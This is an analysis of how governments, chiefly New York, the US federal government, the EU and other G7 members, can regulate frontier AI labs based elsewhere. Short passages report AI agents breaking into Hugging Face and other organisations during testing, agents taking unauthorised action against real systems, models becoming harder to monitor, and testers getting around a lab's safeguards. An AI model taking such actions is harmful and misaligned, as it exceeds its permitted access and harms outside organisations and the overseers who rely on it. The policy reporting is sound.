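New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's SB 53, and it now has the same compute and revenue thresholds. Its incident rules are stricter than SB 53's, requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

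California can use its own courts to collect a fine from a San Francisco lab that ignores SB 53. If a Chinese lab ignored the law, California would have the same trouble collecting as a foreign government would, even though SB 53 applies regardless of where a company has its headquarters. New York's RAISE Act also applies to labs based elsewhere, because it covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The state hosts far fewer frontier developers than California does, and the act binds Californian labs mainly because they have customers in New York.

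### The dispute over federal override

Congress can override state laws, and the Trump administration wants it to. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing his advisers to seek a single federal framework that would replace state AI laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The order also required the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* describes the laws of California and Colorado as the most likely targets.

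The case for federal override of state laws is that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow, and that Californians, who are about 12 per cent of Americans, shouldn't set policy for a national industry. The cost argument is not very strong for frontier developers at the moment, because only a few large companies are affected and the two states' laws are deliberately similar. It would become stronger if ten more states passed conflicting laws.

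Opponents reply that Congress has no law to replace the states' laws. The Senate seemed to share this worry in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The three current proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. An executive order alone can't cancel a state law, so SB 53 will probably survive unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

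### Would a government use these powers against its own companies?

A home government's powers over a lab may change nothing if it never uses them, and it has reasons not to. The lab pays taxes, employs voters and may supply the army. David Sacks, formerly Trump's main adviser on AI, warned in June that restricting American models would put the country's race with China at risk, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

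The incentives are also lopsided because most of a lab's users live abroad. Suppose a safety rule would cost American developers $1 billion and prevent $5 billion of harm worldwide. If harm is spread in the same way as users, about 7 per cent of it falls on the United States:

0.07 × $5 billion = $0.35 billion

A government that counted only American costs and benefits would reject the rule, although the world as a whole would gain $4 billion. This result depends on how harm is distributed. If harm is instead proportional to use, and the American share of use is the 21.6 per cent found for Claude, the domestic benefit is $1.08 billion, slightly more than the rule's cost.

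There is some evidence that governments treat their own companies leniently. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. New York's legislature originally passed the RAISE Act with maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, ten times the final amounts.

The delay to GPT-5.6 is better evidence that the government is willing to restrain developers than the order against Anthropic, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic and had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The order did target one of the country's most valuable start-ups as it prepared to sell shares to the public, but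 it may show that the government will punish a company it dislikes, rather than that it will regulate the industry.

Foreigners also can't assume that a home government will use its powers for their benefit, since the June order treated them as the risk. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and their safety institutes weakens the evidence that every country, including the United States, would need in a crisis caused by AI.

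The home government still matters, because choosing not to regulate most of the world's frontier labs is also a policy. The American government can also make that choice for other governments, by overriding California's law or asking labs to keep models from British testers. Even a power it doesn't use can affect what labs do. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

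This reply works only for governments that have something to restrain. If Portugal leaves frontier developers alone, nothing changes, because it has none.

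## How far can the EU bind labs based elsewhere?

Portugal has no frontier developers to regulate, but as an EU member it helps set the terms on which developers elsewhere can sell to about 450 million people. The EU's power over American and Chinese labs comes mainly from this market, because companies must follow EU rules to sell there, wherever they train their models.

The EU has long applied its safety rules to goods made elsewhere. A toy made in Shenzhen must meet them before a shop in Lisbon can sell it. Kaminski and Selbst (2026) describe the AI Act as built on the same product-safety regime, although its provisions on general-purpose models came later in the drafting and depart from that pattern. Unlike a toy, a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so the Act regulates the model itself as well as its uses.

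### How the AI Act applies to a foreign lab

The Act's duties for model providers apply when a provider "places a model on the market", which means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a business, whether for money or for free. Selling access over the internet, offering the model for download and building it into an app that Europeans can use all count. The location of the company and its servers makes no difference.

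In the hospital example, the American lab places its model on the EU market when it sells SAP access. A lab can also fall under the Act without dealing with any European company. If another firm builds the lab's model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the lab usually still counts as the model's provider, according to guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025. If the lab has clearly ruled out any use of the model in the EU, the firm selling the product takes on the provider's duties instead.

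A lab based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a model on the market there. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. This gives the AI Office a contact in the EU, but no control over the lab's managers, computers or money. Providers of free, open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses a systemic risk.

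| Models | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| Models with systemic risk, in addition | Test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft |

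The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI as examples of systemic risks. Providers must notify the AI Office when they have a model with systemic risk, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

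The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. California's threshold in SB 53 is ten times higher, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's stricter duties, but SB 53 would not require a report on it. For some models, EU law probably requires more of a San Francisco company than SB 53 does.

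The EU's fines are also much larger than those under SB 53, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The EU maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion.

Collecting such a fine is easy if the company has European subsidiaries, and much harder if it has none. The threat of losing the market then has to do most of the work. How the two threats compare depends on how much of its revenue a company earns in the EU:

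maximum fine as a share of one year's EU revenue = 3% / EU share of worldwide revenue

Based on Microsoft's figures for rates of AI use, about a tenth of the world's AI users are in the EU. A lab that earned a tenth of its revenue there could be fined up to 30 per cent of its annual EU sales, which would be painful but much cheaper than leaving for good. If the EU provided less than 3 per cent of the lab's revenue, the maximum fine would exceed a full year's EU sales, and leaving might become attractive.

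### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties for systemic-risk models in only a few lines. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and finished in July 2025, explains in detail how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

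*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send non-signatories more requests for information, so refusing puts a company at a modest disadvantage.

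### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the office can use in sequence. The office can first demand documents and information. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model, with outside experts and access to the source code. Finally, it can tell the provider to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a provider can be fined just for ignoring a request for information.

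So far the AI Office seems to have used only its power to ask for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission did not name the companies. Nemko, a certification company, reports that the Commission left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign providers in the EU, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that systemic-risk models drew extra questions.

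Two incidents tested the office just before the powers took effect. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent running on two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Days later, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese report on the start of enforcement. Commission officials said that both companies had told them before going public, according to a news report on Euronext's website. Both accounts could be true, since the officials may not have told Parliament.

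By October the EU was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission sent them further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

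It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run, so a provider's safety duties can start before release. This reading helps the AI Office regulate models that a lab later sells in Europe, but is much less useful for models that a lab only uses internally.

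The office is also small. It has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, so those teams together have about two people for each company that received a request. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Christoph cites Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Four months without a fine is weak evidence about whether the EU will use its strongest powers. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X within months. It did not issue the first fine under the law, €120 million against X, until December 2025.

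### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments mostly delayed rules about how organisations use AI, and did not change the duties or enforcement dates for general-purpose models.

The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For high-risk systems inside products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028. If the hospital in Lyon started using its AI product for diagnosis today, the lab would already have duties under the Act, but the high-risk rules would not apply to the hospital and SAP for more than a year.

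The Omnibus also tightened some rules. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The AI Office in Brussels now supervises any AI system whose provider also developed the underlying model. This means it supervises ChatGPT in place of 27 national authorities, many of which are not ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point for market surveillance was.

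### The Brussels Effect

EU rules may also change what labs do outside the EU, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels Effect. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the idea to a draft of the AI Act. They distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules elsewhere because it is in their interest, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the rules.

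They give five conditions that make the de facto effect more likely:

- The EU market is large, and multinational companies serve it.
- EU rules are stricter than other countries' rules. Otherwise there is nothing to spread.
- The EU is competent enough to write good rules and enforce them.
- Customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product a little worse or more expensive.
- Making a separate version for the EU is costly, for example because developers would have to split the product early on and maintain two of them.

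For a company, these conditions come down to two comparisons:

stay in the EU if: profit from EU sales > cost of complying there

apply the rule everywhere if: cost of complying elsewhere < cost of a separate EU version

Suppose a safeguard would cost a lab €20 million a year in lost sales outside Europe, and running a separate European model would cost €100 million. The lab would then apply the safeguard everywhere. But if it could switch the safeguard on for European users alone for €1 million, it would do that. The outcome depends on what Bradford calls non-divisibility. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* explains that this means a company can't easily separate its supply for the EU from its supply for the rest of the world.

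The de jure effect has different causes. A government may copy EU rules because it thinks they are good, because the EU promotes them in international bodies, or because the EU rewards copying through trade terms. The de facto effect can also help, since companies that already follow EU rules have to change little when another government copies those rules.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought both effects were likely for parts of the Act. The draft Act they studied had no special rules for foundation models, but they suggested developers might still make their models meet EU requirements by default so that customers could build compliant products on them.

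There is little evidence so far for the de jure effect. Schwab and colleagues found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or similar terms in the laws and policies of their twenty jurisdictions. Only eight of these were for "general-purpose AI", the EU's term, while 27 were for "generative AI". Apart from the EU, only South Korea had attached a duty to a property of the model itself. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also meet two other conditions. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had drafted demanding laws but not passed them by the end of July 2026.

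The clearest recent case of one government changing a frontier model for users everywhere came from the United States. Its June 2026 order against Anthropic led to a new safety classifier for Fable 5. Siegmann and Anderljung had also thought a "Washington Effect" unlikely, because the United States would probably not adopt stricter rules than the EU.

### Can labs keep EU compliance inside the EU?

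Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers over whether companies can limit AI compliance to the markets that require it. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, argued in April 2026 that companies can split AI compliance by market more easily than they could split data protection. To comply with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. With AI, a lab could offer the same model in every market but vary the documents, giving European customers the full risk assessment and everyone else the legal minimum at little extra cost.

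Iradukunda, however, writing in October 2025 for the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety, argued that a lab that signs the Code of Practice will tend to follow it worldwide. The Code's safety measures apply to the model rather than to products built on it, and customising a model for each market is expensive.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing a risk may mean changing the model itself. He thinks the EU can influence these models only if it specifies its requirements early enough. The remaining question is how much of the Code's safety work changes the model.

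One duty makes a good test. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a lab that follows the Code has to assess whether the model could help people hack computer systems, reduce that risk and describe the work in a Safety and Security Model Report. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, an earlier article, says that the report covers how the lab tested the model, under what conditions outsiders or staff tried to break its safeguards, and how it would report incidents. The duty has several parts, and some are much easier to confine to Europe than others:

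| Part of the duty | Could the lab confine it to the EU? |
|---|---|
| Testing the model's hacking ability | No, because there is only one model to test |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by maintaining two models |
| Blocking dangerous requests with a separate classifier | Yes, by checking where the user is |
| Protecting the weights against theft | No, because a thief could use them anywhere |
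| Writing the report and sending it to the AI Office | Yes |

Fable 5's new classifier is a real safety measure, but it doesn't require any change to the model, so Anthropic could have switched it on in some countries and not in others. This supports Christoph, and suggests that Iradukunda's argument about the cost of customising models is weaker than it first appears.

But a classifier that worked only in Europe would meet the duty poorly. An attacker in São Paulo can target the hospital in Lyon, and one in Lyon can evade the classifier by faking their location. If attackers are distributed like AI users in general, about 90 per cent of them are outside the EU and would face no extra safeguard. The Act requires providers to reduce risks to the EU wherever the user is, so the AI Office could reasonably reject a safeguard that covers only European users.

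Iradukunda's conclusion therefore seems right for dangers that cross borders, such as hacking and biological weapons, although cost is not the main reason. Christoph's conclusion seems right for disclosure, and for harms that fall mostly on the user, such as manipulation by a chatbot. A lab could protect European users from those harms without protecting users elsewhere.

Even where a safeguard applies worldwide, the EU may not have caused it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were testing their models for dangerous abilities and publishing safety frameworks before the Code existed, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such frameworks. Showing a Brussels Effect would require an example of a lab adopting a safeguard worldwide that it would have skipped without EU rules, and there is no well-documented example yet.

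EU paperwork can also be used by regulators elsewhere, if it is useful enough. Christoph recommends that Model Reports include a standard summary of the version tested, the access evaluators had and the dangers they looked for. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then rely on the European report instead of asking for another one. He expects that without a common format, labs will have to prepare a separate package for each jurisdiction.

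### Products that reached Europe late or not at all

A company can also respond to EU rules by launching elsewhere first. Several have done so with AI products:

| Product | Launched elsewhere | Launched in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Competition rules for large platforms |
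| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that can read images | September 2024 | Licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation |

None of these delays resulted from the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which did not apply until August 2025. The delays show that companies do treat Europe separately, which counts against the idea that they will automatically build one product for the world. But three of the four products arrived after about four to 18 months, so the companies evidently decided that the market was worth the trouble. Delays are also a convenient way to lobby, and a company that blames regulation for a late launch may have had other reasons for it.

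The dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, shows a different limit on EU power. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a preview version only to selected organisations. *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (Landauro, 2026) reported on 11 May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its own model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet covered access. Later that month Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco and ask the company to make Mythos available in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Agence Europe reported that Anthropic did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access.

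Anthropic restricted Mythos in the United States as well, so it wasn't avoiding European law. But the EU's power depends on its market, so it is weakest when a company isn't trying to sell. According to IAPP, a Commission spokesperson said that from August the AI Office would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed to. That would be straightforward for a model on the EU market, but the legal basis would be much weaker for one that Anthropic kept off it.

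### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration opposes much of the EU's regulation of American technology companies, and has threatened to retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. That December his trade office named European companies, including SAP and Mistral, that could face restrictions in return. The same month, the State Department denied entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under its competition rules for large platforms. Trump then accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

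The threats haven't stopped the AI Office from gaining its powers on schedule. They may have helped delay the high-risk rules, but European companies had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready. The real test will come if the EU imposes a large fine or orders the withdrawal of an American model. Schwab and colleagues note that Anton Leicht, who is sceptical about what countries without frontier labs can achieve, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

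American politics could also make enforcement easier. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for global AI rules, hoping that Trump is weaker now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress.

### Does the EU need labs of its own?

The EU's importance for models sold in Europe hardly depends on hosting labs. If Mistral moved to Montreal, the AI Act would still apply to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and to Mistral as long as it had European customers. In Stanford HAI's figures for 2025, a rule on developers based in the EU would cover one credit out of 89, while a rule on models sold in the EU could cover all 89 if their developers offered them there. The argument that policy in the G7 and EU matters because the labs are there therefore reaches a reasonable conclusion about the EU but gives the wrong reason, since the EU's reach comes mainly from its market.

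The EU matters to labs based elsewhere because it has paying customers, binding rules and an office that can enforce them. A large number of users isn't enough on its own. India has well over one and a half times as many AI users as the EU, but its users bring in less money and it has no comparable law.

Hosting a frontier lab would help the EU most where control over access to its market gives it little leverage. A government with such a lab on its territory can pass a law covering models the lab never releases, as California has, but it is debatable whether the EU's law applies to unreleased models developed elsewhere. The EU also has little leverage over a developer that publishes a model's weights and does no business in Europe.

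The EU's threat to block a model would also be more credible if the EU had its own frontier labs. The American labs know that, at present, losing their leading models would force many European businesses to switch to weaker ones, such as Mistral's.

On the other hand, hosting labs gives governments a reason to regulate them lightly. In November 2023, when the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, partly to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha. If Europe had hosted more labs, the rules that now apply to OpenAI and Anthropic might not have passed.

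## What can the other G7 members do, alone or together?

By the usual tests, the United States is the only one of the 31 G7 and EU countries that hosts a frontier developer, if Google DeepMind counts as American. EU members can rely on the AI Act. The United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have no comparable law, so they better show what a rich country can do without a frontier lab.

### Regulating deployers at home

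The other G7 members could regulate the organisations that deploy the models. Hacker and colleagues expect this to be easier than regulating big technology platforms, partly because of staffing. A regulator of a few very rich companies has to compete with them for experts, and its officials may go easy on a future employer. These problems are smaller for a regulator of hospitals and software firms. Deployers also have a reason to support rules on developers, because they would get safer models and could share liability with the developer.

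The argument depends on deployment staying competitive, so Hacker and colleagues advise governments to first prevent concentration among deployers. It may be too late to do this for chatbots, because OpenAI and Google run the most popular ones themselves. A British regulator with a complaint about ChatGPT has to deal with its developer, OpenAI.

Rules on deployers also work for only some harms. Suppose a hospital in Leeds buys the same SAP product as the hospital in Lyon, and the model sometimes leaves out allergies when it summarises long letters. British regulators can't make the American lab retrain the model, but they can make the hospital check every summary or stop using the product. If a criminal uses the model directly to break into the hospital's computers, though, there is no deployer between the lab and the criminal, so rules about how organisations use AI don't help.

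### Reaching developers through standards

For risks like the second one, Hacker and colleagues propose that countries without labs work together in the bodies that write technical standards, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These bodies usually give each national standards organisation one vote, so Belgium's vote can count as much as that of the United States. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the legal duties it covers. This gives labs that want easy access to the EU market a reason to follow the standard, so the countries that helped write it can influence those labs.

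This could give a small country more influence than its own law would. But the standard matters to the lab mainly because the EU attaches legal consequences to it, so the proposal is largely a way for other countries to use the EU's market power. Hacker and colleagues accept that some countries will still have much more say than others.

Schwab and colleagues note that no European standard for general-purpose models creates a legal presumption of compliance, so the other G7 members have none to borrow yet. The Code of Practice is the nearest equivalent. A lab can cite it as evidence of compliance, but following it doesn't create that presumption.

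### The case against trying

Leicht's January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that middle powers (countries with some weight in AI but no frontier developer) should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese labs develop their models. Leicht is writing for AI safety advocates, many of whom have put their hopes in European law and international treaties.

Leicht thinks the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is an effective tool on paper, but his main concern is enforcement. He argues that if any part of it became a real burden, a lab could ask the US government to step in, and European governments would have to fear retaliation. He also doubts that the Code adds enough to California's SB 53 to justify the effort that went into it.

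Leicht thinks the conditions that once made foreign rules effective have gone. Rules like the GDPR worked because mid-level officials settled them before most politicians were paying attention, and companies had built their systems around them by the time opposition grew. AI is now too prominent for that. He doesn't expect a Democratic administration to welcome European regulation of American labs either.

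He also argues that trying does harm. In the United States, opponents of AI regulation can dismiss it as a European import. In middle powers, safety advocates lose credibility when they ask a government to spend its limited influence in Washington on a benefit that goes mostly to the rest of the world.

Leicht recommends that middle powers prepare for AI that others build. They could invest in defences against hacking and biological attacks, which criminals may direct at rich countries with weak protection. They could also plan for job losses, since a country can't easily tax a foreign lab whose products replace its workers. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) add that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

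The enforcement argument is plausible but untested, because the AI Office has not yet ordered a lab to do anything expensive.

The argument about trade-offs is more convincing for advocates than for governments, because a small movement has few experts and can easily lose its reputation. The British government can pay for better hospital cybersecurity and also require labs to hand over test results. The two policies would support each other, because defenders need to know what the next models can do.

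### What twenty governments have put into law

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues gives some evidence on both sides' claims. Its twenty jurisdictions include the EU, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Italy is missing, though EU law applies there. The researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026, looking for provisions in four areas:

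- assessing systemic risks
- evaluating models, or checking claims about them
- prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and monitoring for serious incidents
- reporting serious incidents

They coded each provision separately, recording who had to act, when, and whether the provision was legally binding. If a full search of a country's documents found nothing in an area, they recorded that too. Outside experts then checked the results for each place.

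Sixteen of the twenty have something in at least three areas, although this counts EU law for Germany and an unpassed bill for Chile. Most of it has little legal force:

85 binding provisions / 382 provisions ≈ 22%

The EU has 26 of the 85 provisions and Brazil has 18. The United Kingdom has 12, all in two laws about online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Japan has 25 provisions, none binding.

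The gap is widest for evaluation. The paper identifies 136 provisions on it, but six are binding and only two, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law, require a model's developer to evaluate it. (The paper's abstract overlooks the Korean requirement and says there is none outside the EU.) Britain, Canada and Japan have no such requirement. Ninety of the 136 provisions let the organisation being checked do the checking itself, and most provisions that name a test don't say what counts as passing.

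However, guidance can have practical force even when it isn't legally binding. A Japanese expert said that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires tests before a system goes into use and again after a major update to the model. It applies only to companies that sell to the government, but regardless of where the model comes from. Canada's voluntary code seems weaker. According to a Canadian expert, it has little influence because the major frontier developers haven't signed it.

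The mapping fits the first half of Hacker and colleagues' case fairly well. Governments regulate local deployers, often through authorities that already supervise them. For example, a bank regulator can tell banks how to use AI without waiting for a new law, and a bank that ignores the advice can expect questions at its next inspection. But Schwab and colleagues studied what the documents require, not whether anyone complies, so they can't show that this kind of regulation works.

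The second half, on joint action, has less support. Only the EU and South Korea impose duties based on properties of the model itself, so countries that wanted a common standard for developers would have little existing law to start from.

Schwab and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that middle powers have already made the shift to deployment that Leicht recommends. Leicht wants governments to build defences and use AI well, whereas the mapping counts rules. It also leaves out defence and national security, where many of those defences would appear. The lack of binding duties on developers also does not show that such duties would fail, since most of these governments have never tried to impose any.

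### Testing without legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can influence frontier labs without a law. The institute measures what new models can do, tries to break their safeguards, and studies "human uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Of the documents in the mapping, only the EU's Code of Practice and the institute's description of its own methods include uplift testing.

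Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute have led at least one lab to change its safeguards. In September 2025 Anthropic said that testers from the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, had found ways around its safeguards, and that one weakness they found led it to restructure them. Those safeguards applied to users well beyond Britain. None of the 12 binding British provisions requires a developer to change anything about a model.

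The institute also gives governments information they would otherwise have to get from the labs. In July 2026 it reported 19 events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

This influence depends on the labs' consent. The institute can't make them fix the problems it finds, and the dispute over Mythos 5.1 showed that the labs may restrict its access when the White House asks. Canada and Japan have similar institutes with the same weakness. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on the results.

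Countries could partly make up for this by sharing what they learn. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a government could keep its own database of serious incidents and pass the information to the AI Office. If British testers found that a model sold in Europe could help attack power grids, they could warn the AI Office. The lab would then face a regulator with legal powers, even though Britain had passed no law. Labs might respond by giving the British testers less access.

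### The Hiroshima code

The G7's main attempt to influence developers as a group is the voluntary code of conduct that came out of the Hiroshima process in October 2023. It was the first international agreement to focus on the most advanced AI systems rather than AI in general. Its 11 points ask developers to:

- find and reduce risks before and after release, including by having people attack the model
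- watch for misuse and incidents, and share information about them
- publish what their systems can and can't do, and how they manage risk
- protect models against theft
- label AI-generated content where possible
- support safety research, socially useful applications and technical standards
- protect personal data and intellectual property

The code included no way to check whether anyone followed it, so the G7 asked the OECD to design a reporting system. Companies fill in a common questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested the system in 2024, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct*, and it opened in February 2025. The OECD says being listed is not an endorsement or a certification.

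Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. By May 2026 the number had reached only 25, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). The OECD (2026) launched a second version that June, which it hopes will attract smaller firms.

Which companies report matters more than how many do, because even a short list can cover a large part of the frontier. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first to report. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together released 38 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted in 2025.

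It is much harder to show that the code or the reports changed what these companies do. The OECD's review of the first reports found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate their models. But the review relied on the companies' own accounts, and the large labs were already testing models and publishing safety policies. There seems to be no published comparison of their practices before and after they reported, and no clear case of a lab adopting a safeguard because of the code. The reports may still be useful to outsiders, who can compare companies' answers to the same questions.

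Governments could strengthen the reporting system by buying AI services only from suppliers that submit a report. This wouldn't require a treaty, and Japan already attaches test requirements to its purchases.

### The Évian summit

By 2025 the G7 had largely moved from managing AI's risks to encouraging its use. According to Shamir and Khullar, the main AI results of that year's summit were a scheme to speed up adoption in government and a plan to help small businesses use AI. The next summit, held in Évian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, had a more urgent subject, because three days before it began the United States had barred foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models.

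The other members wanted access. Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that they were "quite annoyed and upset". European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that safe access to the best models was in both sides' interest, according to The National (2026).

The proposed compromise was a "trusted partners" scheme. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* explains that approved countries or companies could use the restricted models to strengthen their cyber defences. The drawback for the allies, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, is that Washington would decide how far to trust each of them. Nine days after the summit, the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, but it isn't clear how much the summit had to do with it.

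The heads of the leading labs joined the leaders for lunch on the last day and made their own proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both wanted the United States to lead a coalition, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Quartz (2026), citing unnamed people, reports that Amodei asked for coordinated limits on chip exports to China and shared rules on access to the most powerful models. Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies.

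Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred a permanent international body that would set standards for testing and impartially analyze what models can do. He also told the leaders not to leave their responsibilities to labs like his.

A body led by the United States would have the backing of the government that can give orders to the labs, but the other members would depend on that government's goodwill. The body Altman proposes could be more impartial, but a lab could ignore its findings unless governments agreed to act on them. All three men run companies that would benefit from one set of rules instead of many.

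The leaders agreed to much less. They adopted nine statements, on subjects from Ebola to drug trafficking, and none was specifically about AI. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier models. It asks finance ministers and central banks to discuss the risks and opportunities, and a group of cybersecurity experts to share more information, but it places no duty on any developer.

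*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes a further commitment to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. These words aren't in the growth statement, and the paper gives no source for them. They may come from the leaders' call for a safer internet for children, and so address a narrower problem.

At the closing press conference, Macron (2026) went further than the texts, saying the leaders had agreed to build a platform for democracies to set common standards for frontier models and share information about security. He said ministers would finalise the work in September.

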